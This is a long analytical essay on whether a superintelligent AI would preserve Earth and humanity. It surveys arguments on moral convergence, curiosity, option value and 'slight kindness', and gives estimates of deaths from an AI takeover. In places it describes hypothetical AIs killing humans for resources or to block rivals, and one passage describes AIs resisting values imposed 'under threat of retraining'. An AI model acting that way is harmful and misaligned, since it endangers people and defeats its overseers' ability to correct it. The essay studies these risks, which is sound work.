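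These models describe civilizations that influence each other through contact and treaties. A superintelligence with armed probes around every star wouldn't need anyone's agreement, so it could enforce restraint more reliably. But it would first have to expand across the whole region itself. At its borders it might meet an equally advanced rival with different plans, and Sandberg and colleagues expect the two to be about evenly matched. Even inside its borders, other civilizations would exist only if it chose to control them instead of preventing them from arising.

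## Would an advanced mind have its own reasons to preserve living worlds?

Even if nothing forces a superintelligence to stop growing, it might choose to leave living worlds alone. It could have moral reasons; for example, it might discover that destroying such worlds is wrong. It could also have selfish reasons, if a living world were more useful to it than the same matter in another form.

### The Cosmic Stewardship Argument

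The *Cosmic Stewardship Argument* makes a moral case in six premises:

1. Advanced intelligences, whether alien or artificial, probably have ethical frameworks that put sustainability and preservation first.
2. Philosophical and religious traditions treat stewardship as a universal moral principle.
3. Science supports the idea that long-term stability requires preservation.
4. A being able to sustain itself at an advanced level would recognize that all life and systems depend on one another.
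5. Such beings would protect life, knowledge and order.
6. Humanity must adopt the same principles to prepare for meeting them.

The conclusion is that stewardship is a core ethical responsibility for advanced intelligences and humans alike.

The first premise is almost the same claim as the fifth. Anyone who doubts that a superintelligence would protect Earth already doubts the first premise, so the argument can persuade them only if the other premises support it independently.

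The second premise rests on evidence about humans, who have always needed soil and clean water. Even humans disagree about what stewardship is for. Svoboda (2009) distinguishes the human-centered view that we should preserve nature so people can live well and enjoy it from the nature-centered view that we should preserve it even if nobody benefits. A machine that learned the human-centered view from us would have no reason to keep the forests if humans died out, while one that learned the nature-centered view might keep the forests but not the humans.

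The third premise is true of creatures that live in ecosystems. Farmers who kill the insects that pollinate their crops lose the crops, but a superintelligence running on solar collectors in space doesn't depend on crops. As for the fourth, knowing that humans depend on plants is as useful for harming humans as for helping them. The sixth premise is about what humans should do, so it isn't evidence about other minds.

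The abstract of the *Cosmic Stewardship Argument* also describes stewardship as preserving "the influence of the divine". Someone who believes in a God who cares about creation has a separate reason to think stewardship is right. But many people with that belief have cut down forests, so one would still have to explain why a machine would act on it.

Filling the gap requires several claims about morality. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, lists three: there are moral truths that don't depend on anyone's goals, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is skeptical of it. The stewardship argument also requires that these truths favor preserving living worlds.

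Philosophers are divided on these claims. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned toward moral realism, the view that objective moral truths exist. About 41% accepted or leaned toward moral internalism, the view that sincerely judging an act to be right necessarily gives a person some reason or motivation to do it. If the two opinions were independent, about 27% would hold both. Dung expects realists to be more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real share is probably lower.

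### Would intelligence lead to morality?

In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) compares moral truth with mathematics. If a human, an AI and an alien each prove a theorem correctly, they all reach the same result. If moral truths are real in the same way, there is a decent chance they would also agree about right and wrong. Sekatskaya doesn't call this agreement certain, because even if moral truths are real, what they are and how humans or AI systems could discover them would remain open questions.

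Häggström was replying to two philosophers, Müller and Cannon, who imagine a superintelligence with the goal of winning at Go. People who worry about AI suppose it could conclude that it should rob a bank to bribe its opponent, or kill all humans to improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it would stop reasoning before considering whether killing everyone was bad or whether winning at Go was worth it. They argue that a mind that far outperforms humans in nearly every field should be better at ethics too.

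Another philosopher, Railton, suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to what matters morally may have a common root. Part of the evidence comes from research that found problems in how psychopaths think. If Railton is right, it would be hard to remove an AI's moral sensitivity without also damaging its ability to solve problems. An immoral superintelligence would still be possible, but unlikely to arise by default.

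Defenders of the orthogonality thesis can accept that a superintelligence would be excellent at ethics because, as Dung points out, the thesis separates intelligence from final goals, not from moral reasoning. An atheist can be an expert on what a religion forbids without feeling any need to obey. Similarly, a superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in history without caring about their conclusions.

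Reflection might not change a superintelligence's goals, either. In Häggström's example, a paperclip maximizer considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It judges both goals by how many paperclips they would lead to, because that is the only standard it has, so it nearly always keeps its current goal. An exception would be if a more powerful AI threatened to destroy every paperclip it found unless the maximizer switched goals, and promised to maintain 10¹⁷ paperclips if it did.

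Dung argues that even moral internalism wouldn't protect us, because it is a view about what counts as a sincere moral judgment. If a superintelligence said that killing was wrong and then killed everyone, an internalist would conclude that it hadn't sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

Believers in moral convergence can answer that the paperclip example starts with a mind whose goal is already fixed. Häggström concedes that using the example against them is partly circular. If moral truths compelled every intelligent agent, no superintelligence could keep paperclips as its final goal.

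Dung replies with evidence from reinforcement learning, in which developers train a system by rewarding some results. This training can make a system very good at earning almost any reward, however pointless. Some game-playing programs have learned to go in circles forever because that collects points. But Dung leaves open whether training on an arbitrary reward could produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence. If an AI can only practically gain those abilities by learning from people, as Sekatskaya thinks current models do, it might also absorb some human values.

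An AI that absorbed humane values would have a reason to keep them. Sekatskaya imagines a "Psychopathy Pill" that would make people stop caring about babies. Anyone who cares about babies would refuse it, even for a reward. An AI that cared about humans might refuse to delete that concern for the same reason, just as the paperclip maximizer refuses to give up paperclips. The AI would then use its intelligence to protect whatever goals it already had, good or bad. Sekatskaya expects an AI to keep humane values only if it identifies with them, and to try to get rid of values that developers imposed under threat of retraining.

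### Is ethics an attractor?

A shared ethics might also arise because it is useful, even if there are no moral truths. The AI researcher Mark Waser claims that ethics has a universal foundation that is an attractor for intelligent behavior. An attractor is a state that a system tends to reach from many starting points, as marbles dropped into a bowl settle at the bottom.

The usual reason to expect such an attractor is that agents who meet repeatedly do better by cooperating. Suppose two agents each earn 3 points in every round in which they both cooperate. An agent that cheats a cooperating partner earns 5, but the partner never cooperates again and both earn 1 in each later round. If there is always a 90% chance of another round, the agents play 10 rounds on average. Cooperating throughout then earns an average of 30 points, while cheating in the first round earns 5 + 9 = 14. With these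 scores, cooperation is better whenever the chance of another round is above 50%.

Now suppose one agent is strong enough to seize its partner's resources permanently and earn 5 in every round. Seizing them is worth 50, and cooperation would not be better however likely future rounds were. A superintelligence might therefore cooperate with its equals, but this gives it no reason to cooperate with humans once it no longer needs them.

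Jariwala (2025), in *Ethical Attractors*, proves that agents following common rules, such as copying the majority or learning from rewards, will probably converge on an attractor. The proof covers games with a single quantity that rises whenever a player does better by changing its own move. But the payoffs determine whether that quantity is highest when everyone cooperates. If the two agents above meet only once and a cheated partner earns nothing, the quantity is highest when both cheat.

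Cooperation also may not extend to everyone. Sekatskaya suggests that intelligent social beings might evolve similar norms, much as sharks and dolphins evolved similar shapes, and that any social species would probably forbid killing members of its own group. A society of AI systems could follow that rule and still use Earth for raw materials. Designers might therefore have to build in more than a tendency to cooperate. In *Implementing a Safe “Seed” Self*, Waser writes that a critical early design decision is how human-like to make an AI's self, especially whether to require moral emotions that the AI could modify no more than humans can modify theirs.

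Häggström describes a possibility between complete freedom of goals and a single morality, in which AI systems that revise their goals might settle at one of a limited number of end points. Designers would then have to work out which end points were good and give the AI a starting goal that led to one of them.

### Would true morality protect Earth?

A superintelligence that discovered the moral truth and obeyed it might still destroy Earth. Häggström recalls a passage in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) about what such an AI would do if pleasure were the only good. It would turn as much matter as it could into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram each second. Human brains are far from the best arrangement for this, so everyone would die. Bostrom suggests setting aside the Milky Way for humans and animals and using the other hundred billion galaxies for pleasure. But this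 is a compromise with human interests, and an AI that followed only this morality would have no reason to accept it.

Other moralities would only partly protect us. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) considers AI systems with a duty not to lie to or kill humans, and notes that such systems might not care whether humans flourished. Chakrabarti (2025), in an open letter to future AI systems, suggests that a universal morality might value preserving life and preventing unnecessary suffering. These aims can conflict, because wild animals suffer from hunger, parasites and predators.

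*The Superwisdom Thesis* claims that any mind able to improve itself repeatedly would recognize objective value, including the value of complexity. On this view, turning the biosphere into computers would be a mistake because it would reduce billions of years of evolved complexity to "uniform simplicity". The essay supports this with facts about efficient shapes, such as the hexagons in a honeycomb. Hexagons do divide a surface into equal cells with the least wall, but that matters only to a mind that already wants to use less wall, and it gives no reason to preserve bees. Even a mind that valued complexity might replace a forest with something more complex.

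### Are living worlds too interesting to destroy?

*Superintelligence does not imply benevolence* (Fox and Shulman, 2010) considers three ways that intelligence might make an AI kinder. The AI might find kindness useful, keep a kind disposition it already had, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. Fox and Shulman doubt that any of these would be enough without deliberate design. Only the first could work for an AI with no concern for life, and it requires living worlds to be useful to that AI.

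One possible use of living worlds is as a source of information. In 2023 Elon Musk said that his company xAI would aim for a "maximally curious" AI, because such an AI would find a world with humanity more interesting than one without it. Fortune (2023) paraphrased this as saying we might survive if the AI found us more amusing than rocks in space. In a 2026 podcast, Musk similarly suggested that an AI trying to understand the universe would want to see where humanity goes.

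Even a superintelligence that didn't value knowledge for its own sake could have reason to preserve life for study, because knowledge helps with almost any goal. Life on Earth is the result of about four billion years of trial and error. A superintelligence could simulate evolution, but it couldn't be sure of getting the same results. If life is rare, Earth may hold information that exists nowhere else within reach. Interfering with Earth could also spoil that information, which would be a reason to watch from a distance.

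*Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) argues that an AI's curiosity about living things might not protect them. Scientists are curious about fruit flies, but their research usually harms the flies. A curious AI might help half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might also scan everyone, destroy the originals and run simulations that need few resources. Once it had learned enough about us, it could take Earth apart to build a particle accelerator.

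Musk's comparison of humans with rocks also sets too low a standard. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* objects that the AI would compare us with everything else it could do with the same resources. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* similarly argues that a superintelligence could build new minds to study, and that for almost any set of values the most fascinating possible mind would not be human.

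An AI that wanted only the information could store it in very little space. A human genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth two bits, so the genomes of 8 billion people would take up about 6 × 10¹⁸ bytes. Stored at the density of DNA, they would weigh about 13 milligrams. Brains hold much more. If a detailed scan of one took 10¹⁵ bytes, which is a guess, scans of everyone would weigh about 18 kilograms at the same density.

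Keeping people alive would take more material, but still far less than a planet. In *Message to Any Future AI*, written partly for AI systems to read, Turchin (2021) estimates that a small group would need a space base of several thousand tons or less. At 10 tons per person, all of humanity would need about 100 billion tons, or one 60-billionth of Earth's mass. Turchin therefore considers preserving the whole planet the strategy that would use the most resources for an AI in its early stages.

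The information argument also weakens over time. If the agent learned half of what remained to be known every century, less than 0.1% would be left after 1,000 years. But life keeps producing new information, and human societies produce it much faster than forests do. An agent that only wanted to know how biology works would have no lasting reason to leave humans alone, but one that valued this new information, found nothing better to study and did not want to disturb what it studied would have such a reason.

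### Earth as a backup

An advanced mind might also preserve living worlds as insurance. If a disaster destroyed every advanced machine, intelligence might evolve again from the remaining life, or surviving humans might rebuild technology.

A superintelligence could protect itself in simpler ways, such as storing copies of itself around other stars. If three copies each had an independent 1% chance of failing, all three would fail only once in a million cases, and a living Earth would add almost no protection. But the failures might not be independent, because a single flaw in the AI's design could ruin every copy while leaving bacteria, trees and people unharmed. Chakrabarti makes a related argument for keeping different kinds of minds, since humans may handle information in ways that complement an AI's.

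This is a better reason to keep life than to keep machines of the same design, but new minds would have their own goals. An AI that wants paperclips gains nothing from another intelligent species unless that species makes paperclips. Humans who had lived through its takeover would be unlikely to rebuild it and might build a rival.

Evolution would also be a slow and uncertain backup. Complex life on Earth probably has only about another billion years left, and if the last steps toward intelligence are hard, they might not happen again in time. Humans would be a much faster backup, so this argument gives an agent more reason to keep humans than to keep other species. But a small colony or a store of frozen embryos might be enough, and putting them far from Earth would protect them from disasters there. Unlike curiosity, the need for a backup lasts as long as the agent can't rule out a disaster.

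### The value of waiting

Turchin points out that an AI can kill humanity later if it needs to, but can't undo the killing afterward. This benefit of keeping a choice open is called option value, and a simple example shows when it would protect Earth.

Suppose an agent would gain 1 unit of value by harvesting Earth now, or 0.99 by harvesting it in a century. There is a 5% chance that during the century it will discover a use for a living Earth worth 3 units, perhaps as a source of knowledge it didn't know it needed. Otherwise a living Earth is worth nothing to it. The agent could also scan Earth before destroying it, and restore it later if it turned out to be useful. The example ignores the resources the scan would take.

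| Choice | If a use turns up (5%) | If not (95%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy Earth now, with no record | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait a century, then decide | 3 | 0.99 | 1.09 |
| Scan and destroy, with restoration costing 2 | 1 + 3 − 2 = 2 | 1 | 1.05 |
| Scan and destroy, with restoration costing 0.5 | 1 + 3 − 0.5 = 3.5 | 1 | 1.13 |

Waiting is better than destroying Earth without a record, even though the agent will probably never find a use for the planet. But if restoration costs less than about 1.2, scanning Earth and then destroying it is better still. Chakrabarti suggests that rebuilding a whole planet might cost more than the agent gained by taking it apart. If the agent needed only one species or one chemical, though, the cost would be low.

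More generally, let *p* be the chance of discovering a use, *V* what that use is worth and *d* what the agent loses by waiting. If it can't restore Earth, waiting is better when

pV + (1 − p)(1 − d) > 1,

which means that *p* must be greater than d/(V − 1 + d). In the example, that threshold is about 0.5%. If the chance of finding a use starts at 5% and halves every century as the agent learns more, the agent waits four centuries and then destroys Earth.

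Waiting could be dangerous for the agent if humans could still stop it. Suppose the rest of the universe is worth a billion times as much to it as Earth, and waiting gives humans a one-in-a-billion chance of keeping it from getting any of it. If Earth's value is 1, the expected loss is also 1, far more than the 0.09 the agent gains by waiting. Turchin replies that an AI could make itself invulnerable instead of killing people, and that an attack would provoke resistance. Turchin puts the chance that messages like this would make an unsafe AI safer at around 1%.

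Option value is the best of these selfish reasons for leaving Earth itself intact, because the agent doesn't know which parts it will need. That uncertainty gives the agent no reason to favor humans over beetles. If humans were the only dangerous part, the agent could remove them and keep everything else. Turchin asks any AI that must kill people to freeze or scan their brains first, so that it could bring them back.

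### Protecting nature from people

An AI that cared about living worlds for their own sake might not treat humans the way we would like. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo estimate that humans and their livestock outweigh all wild mammals by more than 20 to 1. A superintelligence that wanted to restore wild ecosystems might ban most farming, limit births or move people off whole continents. Turchin quotes a Reddit user who suggests an AI might manage us like wildlife, mostly leaving us alone but killing some of us when we caused problems.

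A mind with better ethics than ours might also interfere with practices we consider ordinary. An article in the online magazine Mindplex describes a hypothetical anthropologist who calls the police to stop a tribe from sacrificing children, despite its elders' protests, and then a superintelligence that learns humans claim to respect conscious life but eat animals. The Cambridge philosophers Price and Vold ask whether an AI reliably aligned with human values would eventually have to police those values, trading people's autonomy for safety.

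An AI that cared about nature wouldn't necessarily stay on Earth. In *Greening the Universe*, Owe (2022) argues that the moral value of ecosystems is a reason to expand into space. A superintelligence that agreed might want as many stars as a paperclip maximizer would, but use them to support ecosystems.

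## Would a superintelligence pay a very small cost to spare Earth?

An AI with no interest in living worlds might leave Earth alone because it has better places to go. In *AI's Will Save Us All*, the mathematical physicist Frank Tipler (2015) sees no reason for humans and AIs to fight. Humans can live only in a thin shell of air around one planet, while AIs "will have the entire universe in which to expand". He expects them to leave and never look back, as most of our ancestors left the Rift Valley in East Africa.

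But people who leave a place can still want what is in it, and descendants of the humans who left Africa came back for its gold and ivory. Tipler himself says that AIs might take other planets apart, and he doesn't explain why Earth would be an exception. He argues separately that AIs would be peaceful, because science depends on exchanging ideas without violence and AIs would start out with that attitude. If he is right, that attitude would protect us, and the size of the universe would only make generosity easier.

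Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on AI existential risk* (2025) quotes a more cautious proposal from the economist Noah Smith, which is to speed up the development of space so that humans and AIs compete less for scarce resources. Space is far less hostile to robots and computers than to humans. Smith offers this as an addition to alignment, the effort to give AI systems the goals their developers intend. An AI that already had factories on the Moon would lose less time by leaving Earth alone. Smith also notes that people's consumption of goods has leveled off as societies have grown richer, but this is reassuring only if a superintelligence would also reach a point where it had no use for more.

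### What the comparison with a billionaire refutes

In 2024, Yudkowsky replied to effective accelerationists, who want faster AI development. Many of them say that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is big. Yudkowsky responds that Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is no reason to expect a gift of $77 from him. The comparison is deliberately narrow and allows that Arnault may give some money away. Yudkowsky adds that even if Arnault spent $77 at a time on random things until he was broke, he could pay for only about two billion of them. There are far more possible things to spend $77 on, so any particular one would almost certainly get nothing.

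*To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, makes the same point with smaller amounts. You could easily keep 41 stones in your house, but you almost certainly don't. Most people also don't give the nearest anthill the small amount of sugar that would keep it well fed.

Let *v* be the value an agent puts on a living Earth and *c* the value of what it gives up by sparing it. The agent spares Earth if *v* is greater than *c*. An argument from the size of the universe can show that *c* is small compared with everything the agent has, but if *v* is zero, any positive *c* is too much. Yudkowsky's reply therefore refutes the inference that Earth is safe from an AI that doesn't care about it, but it doesn't show that *v* is zero.

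A superintelligence that cared a lot about people could keep them alive even if the solar system had little energy to offer, but for one that cared only slightly, the amount of energy would matter a great deal. Suppose it would spend a billionth of its energy on life on Earth. If it had only the sunlight that reaches Earth, a billionth would be 170 million watts, enough to power the bodies of 1.7 million people. If it had the Sun's whole output, a billionth would be more than twice the sunlight that reaches Earth now.

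So abundance alone could not protect Earth, but abundance combined with slight caring could. Yudkowsky complains that people who lose the argument from abundance switch to saying that AIs will love us, and switch back when someone disputes that. He is right that each claim needs its own support. The rest of the debate is mostly about whether slight caring is likely.

### Could humans build a rival?

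Soares argues that an indifferent AI would have a reason to kill us besides taking the energy in the biosphere. People who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a real threat to the first.

He also doubts that our treatment of cows is a good precedent. Humans haven't replaced cows partly because we don't yet know how to rearrange their matter into something more useful to us. If laboratories learn to grow meat cheaply, the number of cows may collapse as the number of horses did. A superintelligence could replace humans in the same way much sooner.

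A richer universe makes the argument about rivals stronger, because a rival would have more to take. If humans left free had a one-in-a-trillion chance of building a rival that seized half of 20 billion galaxies, the expected loss would be a hundredth of a galaxy, or at least 500 million stars. That is vastly more than the sunlight Earth would use.

An AI that had seized all power could prevent humans from building a rival without killing everyone, because it would control the chip factories and power stations that a rival project would need and could watch them. Soares thinks that taking humans apart would probably be easier than making everything the AI builds secure against whatever humans build next. If that's right, an AI that was indifferent to humans would kill them. An AI that cared slightly might guard the factories instead, so the threat of a rival makes sparing humanity harder,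 but the AI's preferences still matter.

### Christiano's case for slight kindness

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks an AI takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing billions of people. In an online exchange with Soares, he agreed that AIs wouldn't get humane values automatically, but disputed that they would almost certainly care so little about us that they would kill us for our atoms.

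Christiano uses "kindness" narrowly, to mean caring whether the weak agents that happen to exist get what they want. He measures it by the share of its resources an agent would spend on helping them get it. He thinks humanity would spend much more than a millionth. World output is over $100 trillion a year, so a millionth is about $100 million, and a few large animal charities together spend more than that. Humans kill cows in enormous numbers for food, but Christiano claims only that we wouldn't kill them for arbitrarily small benefits.

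Humans are the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed, and they have at least this much kindness. Christiano therefore finds it odd to be 90% sure that an AI would have less than a trillionth, which is a million times less than that. One example is weak evidence, but he thinks the opposing argument is weaker because it relies on guesses about which goals evolution and training tend to produce.

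One objection is that every species might think its own quirks are universal. Someone who predicted that AIs would like art because humans do would be making that mistake. Christiano answers that humans ask about kindness because they want to know whether they will survive, not because they happen to be kind. Any species about to build something more powerful than itself would want to know the same thing, whether or not its own members were kind.

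He also argues that messy minds have more chances to be kind. Suppose an AI has 1,000 separate desires and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of including some concern for existing weak agents. If the chances are independent, the AI has a 63% chance of having at least one such desire, compared with about 10% if it has 100 desires. The argument depends on the desires being varied as well as numerous, because if they all came from one source and were kind or unkind together, the chance would stay at 0.1% even with 1,000 of them.

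The same variety could produce cruelty. A participant in a related discussion asked why an AI that devoted a trillionth of its preferences to kindness wouldn't devote another trillionth to enjoying its enemies' suffering. Christiano thinks training is much less likely to produce spite than kindness, since an AI gains little from spite during training. The participant replied that developers might train AIs against each other, or might try to teach them a sense of justice and make them vengeful instead. Christiano's 50% already includes cases where an AI's preferences about humans are incompatible with our survival.

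Christiano expects competition to put little pressure on AIs to give up very small amounts of kindness. Suppose two AIs double their resources every year, except that one diverts a millionth of its growth to looking after humans. After 100 doublings, it is only 0.007% smaller than the other. Critics reply that early AIs might build generations of successors, and that the ones best at seizing resources would take over. An AI could survive this competition by putting off its kindness until it was secure. But that wouldn't help people who needed protection in the meantime, unless the AI had stored enough information to bring them back.

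**Would training produce it?** Humans evolved to be kind without anyone designing them that way, so Christiano doesn't think AIs need perfect training to end up slightly kind. Developers train them to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and reward them for behaving kindly. Yudkowsky has listed about ten accidents of human history that encouraged kindness, including the need to trade favors and the use of empathy to predict other people. Christiano thinks such a long list counts against Yudkowsky's conclusion, because if many unrelated things can make a mind kinder, other kinds of minds will probably have some of them too.

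Christiano found one argument against expecting kindness from AI compelling. Evolution shaped human motives, including kindness, while our ancestors were not very intelligent, and then had little time to remove kindness once humans could calculate what they lost by it. AI developers, by contrast, keep training systems as they become more capable. Enough training will eventually remove kindness if it lowers a system's scores, but training won't select against kindness that raises the scores or leaves them unchanged.

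### How many kinds of caring would keep us alive?

Soares grants that an AI spending even a trillionth of its resources on existing people, in exactly the right way, would give them a decent chance of an enjoyable future. He doubts that an AI would care in the right way. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the same website, lists ways of caring that could go wrong:

- The AI grants any wish, and somebody wishes for humanity's destruction.
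- It keeps people apart for safety, and most of them ruin their lives with badly chosen wishes.
- It satisfies people's desires for cruelty and revenge as well as for love.
- It enforces the values of the 2020s forever.
- It counts nearly all animals equally and builds a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous ones.
- It scans everyone's brains, puts them in a simulation and leaves the first person to master it as permanent dictator.

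One preference can also distort another. People who love nature might still remove parasites that eat their hosts alive, or mosquitoes that kill children. Similarly, an AI that wanted to preserve humans might first alter them to suit its other preferences.

Soares gives another reason why an AI might not spend even a small budget on us. He might pay $5 to satisfy the desires of all fish, but not if the same $5 could help them develop into creatures that understood friendship. Similarly, an AI could set aside a billionth of its resources for "people getting what they want" and spend it all on new minds that were easier to please. Sparing humanity and creating these minds would each take few resources, but they would compete for the same budget.

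Christiano replies that Soares makes kindness sound stranger than it is. If you try to help someone and they object, you normally try something else. An AI could discover that humans don't want to die without a complete theory of what they would want after long reflection. Another participant suggests that the simplest form of respect might be not interfering at all.

Christiano makes the stronger case on whether humans would survive. Several items on the website's list leave people alive, at least for a while, and Soares's argument better supports a warning that the future would be bad than a prediction that everyone would die. During the exchange, Soares moved slightly toward thinking that an AI might keep today's humans and warp them instead of killing them. He still expected most kinds of caring by an AI to leave people dead, though he wasn't sure he would give that a probability above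 90%.

But the kindness Christiano describes is concern for agents that want things, so it doesn't protect Earth for its own sake. Forests and rivers would survive only if people wanted them enough, or if the AI also cared about wild animals.

Oliver Habryka, another participant, raises a deeper objection. He expects that as an AI learns more, its idea of kindness will stop making sense to it. He compares this with someone from an earlier age asking why future people do nothing for the spirits that make plants grow. Future people do nothing because they no longer believe the spirits exist, not because they have become cruel. A superintelligence might similarly decide that it was confused to favor the beings who happen to exist now over better ones it could create. Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, finds this implausible. He thinks that however long most humans thought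 about it, they would still want to preserve people who wanted to live.

Whether a superintelligence would still care about people after long reflection is hard to settle, because nobody has seen a mind reflect on its values for that long. Someone who cares about spirits loses the object of that care on learning that spirits don't exist, but learning that better minds are possible doesn't show that existing people have no desires.

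### A share of wealth or a fixed exchange rate?

Even an AI that cared about humans in the right way might not care enough. Much depends on whether it would give up a fixed share of its resources for them or only a fixed amount.

Suppose an agent can reach *N* stars and loses a billionth of them through the delay if it spares Earth. One agent values a living Earth as much as 1,000 stars, however many it has. Its utility is

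U = S + 1,000E,

where S is the number of stars it gets and E is 1 if Earth survives and 0 if it doesn't. It spares Earth if the delay loses it fewer than 1,000 stars.

Another agent gets less from each extra star as it grows richer. Its utility is

U = ln S + kE.

If the agent loses a small fraction *f* of its stars, ln S falls by about *f*, so it spares Earth if *k* is greater than *f*, however many stars it has. In the table, *k* is five billionths.

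| Stars within reach | Stars lost by sparing Earth | Agent with a fixed exchange rate | Agent with a fixed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹¹ | 100 | Spares Earth | Spares Earth |
| 10¹² | 1,000 | Has no preference | Spares Earth |
| 10¹⁵ | 1 million | Destroys Earth | Spares Earth |
| 10²² | 10 trillion | Destroys Earth | Spares Earth |

With 10¹¹ stars, the agent with the fixed exchange rate is the more generous one, since it would give up as much as a hundred-millionth of its wealth. It becomes dangerous as the reachable universe grows, so Tipler's argument works in reverse for this agent. Earth's sunlight is the same tiny fraction of one star's output in a universe of any size, but a delay loses more stars when more are within reach.

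A critic of Greenblatt's estimate thinks that AIs would by default value things at a fixed exchange rate. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at $0.05 spends the whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than 1% of it on apples. An agent needs diminishing returns or a taste for variety to spend a little on everything. The critic adds that a weak preference may not last through a long plan. If an AI has a 99% chance of sticking with Earth's preservation at each step, it has only a 0.7% chance of doing so for all of 500 steps.

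Greenblatt answers that caring slightly means being willing to spend a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources, even after learning how much those resources could achieve. He thinks this kind of preference is natural and that people often have it. Even people who mostly judge actions by their total consequences probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

This example may show an absolute rule against killing rather than a fixed share. Someone who refuses to kill for a galaxy may also refuse to kill for ten billion. Such a rule would protect humanity better than either utility function in the table, but an AI might follow it only in situations like those in its training. The critic accepts that humans often think in shares but doubts that systems trained by reward would. Neither side has direct evidence about a superintelligence, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares's Theorem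 3 does not cover agents that think in shares.

### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt's 2025 essay for Redwood Research assumes that an AI takeover has happened and estimates how many people would die. It excludes takeovers in which AIs gain power through deals with humans and largely keep those deals. Greenblatt calls the numbers guesses, but gives enough of them to show where they come from.

**Industrial expansion.** Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep humans alive. This includes cases where someone else would pay it to do so. There is about a 20% chance that a small motive isn't enough, which leaves

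0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68,

or about 70%, that a motive exists and is enough. Greenblatt also gives a 30% chance that the AI would spend more than a thousandth of its resources on keeping humans alive. This lowers the 20% to about 15%, and some AIs may not want fast growth at all. The result is a 25% chance that industry kills a large fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

A small motive to spare Earth might not be enough for an impatient AI. Greenblatt sets the threshold at losing more than a millionth of what the AI values by waiting a month. An agent that discounted the future by only 1% a year would exceed this, since delaying everything by a month would lose about 0.08% of its plan's value. That loss is more than 50 million times the share of galaxies that a month's delay puts out of reach. Greenblatt replies that impatient AIs would also have less reason to take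 over and more reason to accept deals from humans.

An AI could lose even more by delaying if it has a competitor. Suppose two equally large AIs double their industry every month and divide resources in proportion to size. If one stops for a month to protect humans, it ends up with a third of the resources instead of half. An AI that would sacrifice only a billionth of its resources wouldn't stop. But if both agreed to wait, neither would fall behind, so Greenblatt counts only races in which the AIs fail to coordinate.

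An AI might also care slightly but neglect to act on it. People and organizations rarely do a good job of tiny tasks unrelated to their main work, even when those tasks take little effort. Greenblatt thinks such neglect is possible but unlikely for an AI running an enormous industrial expansion.

Training might leave an AI with strong preferences about humans that are incompatible with their survival. For example, it might want to change people so much that they would consider the change as bad as death. Greenblatt estimates an 8% chance that this leads to many deaths and a 4% chance that it leads to human extinction.

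During a takeover, an AI might kill large numbers of people to gain or keep power, and failed attempts by other AIs could also kill many. If industry doesn't cause extinction, Greenblatt expects these events to kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance that they kill everyone. A weaker AI would have more reason to kill because it would be less certain of winning. A stronger one might keep people alive as allies while it still needed them. If the AI cared only slightly about people, that would do little to protect them, because sparing them would put its whole future at risk instead of a month.

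The chances of extinction from the three causes add up to 24%. If they were independent, the combined chance would be slightly lower:

1 − 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95 ≈ 22%.

Greenblatt rounds the chance that a takeover kills everyone to 25%. In the other 75% of takeovers, about 35% of people die on average, which adds roughly 26 percentage points and brings expected deaths to about 50% of people. This is an average over takeovers that range from killing almost nobody to killing everyone.

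The estimate depends most on the 85%. In the table, the 80% chance that a small motive is enough stays fixed, and only the chance that the AI has such a motive varies.

| Chance of at least a small motive | Chance that it is missing or not enough |
|---|---|
| 85% (Greenblatt) | 32% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 15% | 88% |
| 1% | 99% |

In a later discussion, Greenblatt put the chance that an AI would itself be slightly kind at roughly 50%, and gave more weight to others compensating it for sparing Earth. Someone who expected no such compensation would therefore start from the second row. One reader of the Redwood Research essay put the chance at no more than 10–15% for all sources of caring combined.

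That reader argues that instilling even slight concern for humans in an AI would take great skill, and that developers with such skill wouldn't lose control of it. On this view, a takeover is evidence that the AI doesn't care about humans. This is a good argument against strong concern but a weaker one against slight concern, because an AI that would give humans a billionth of the universe still has nearly as much to gain from a takeover as one that would give them nothing. An AI could also have picked up slight concern by accident, as Christiano suggests.

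### Why Levin expects more deaths

Levin published a different set of guesses in 2026, covering superintelligence in general rather than only takeover. Levin gives a 29% chance that humans go extinct or that only a tiny remnant survives in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that between 1% and 99% of people die, and a 63% chance that fewer than 1% die. If there is a takeover, Levin expects about 89% of people to die.

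That last number is consistent with the others if every takeover falls into the two deadlier groups and an average of half of all people die in the middle group. Expected deaths given takeover are then (29 + 4) / 37, or 89%. But some takeovers might kill hardly anyone. If a tenth of the cases in the 63% group were takeovers that killed no one, expected deaths given takeover would fall to about 76%. Part of the gap between Levin's and Greenblatt's estimates may therefore come from what each counts as a takeover.

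The rest comes from Levin's belief that middling death tolls are rare. Besides arguing that humans would fight back, Levin compares takeover with airliner accidents. Most accidents kill nobody, about half of the deadly ones kill everyone on board, and only a few kill just some of the people. Societies also have defenses that work well until they fail, such as hospitals, which hold down deaths in a pandemic until they run out of room, and armies, which can protect civilians until they lose. A superintelligence would either face working defenses or overwhelm them.

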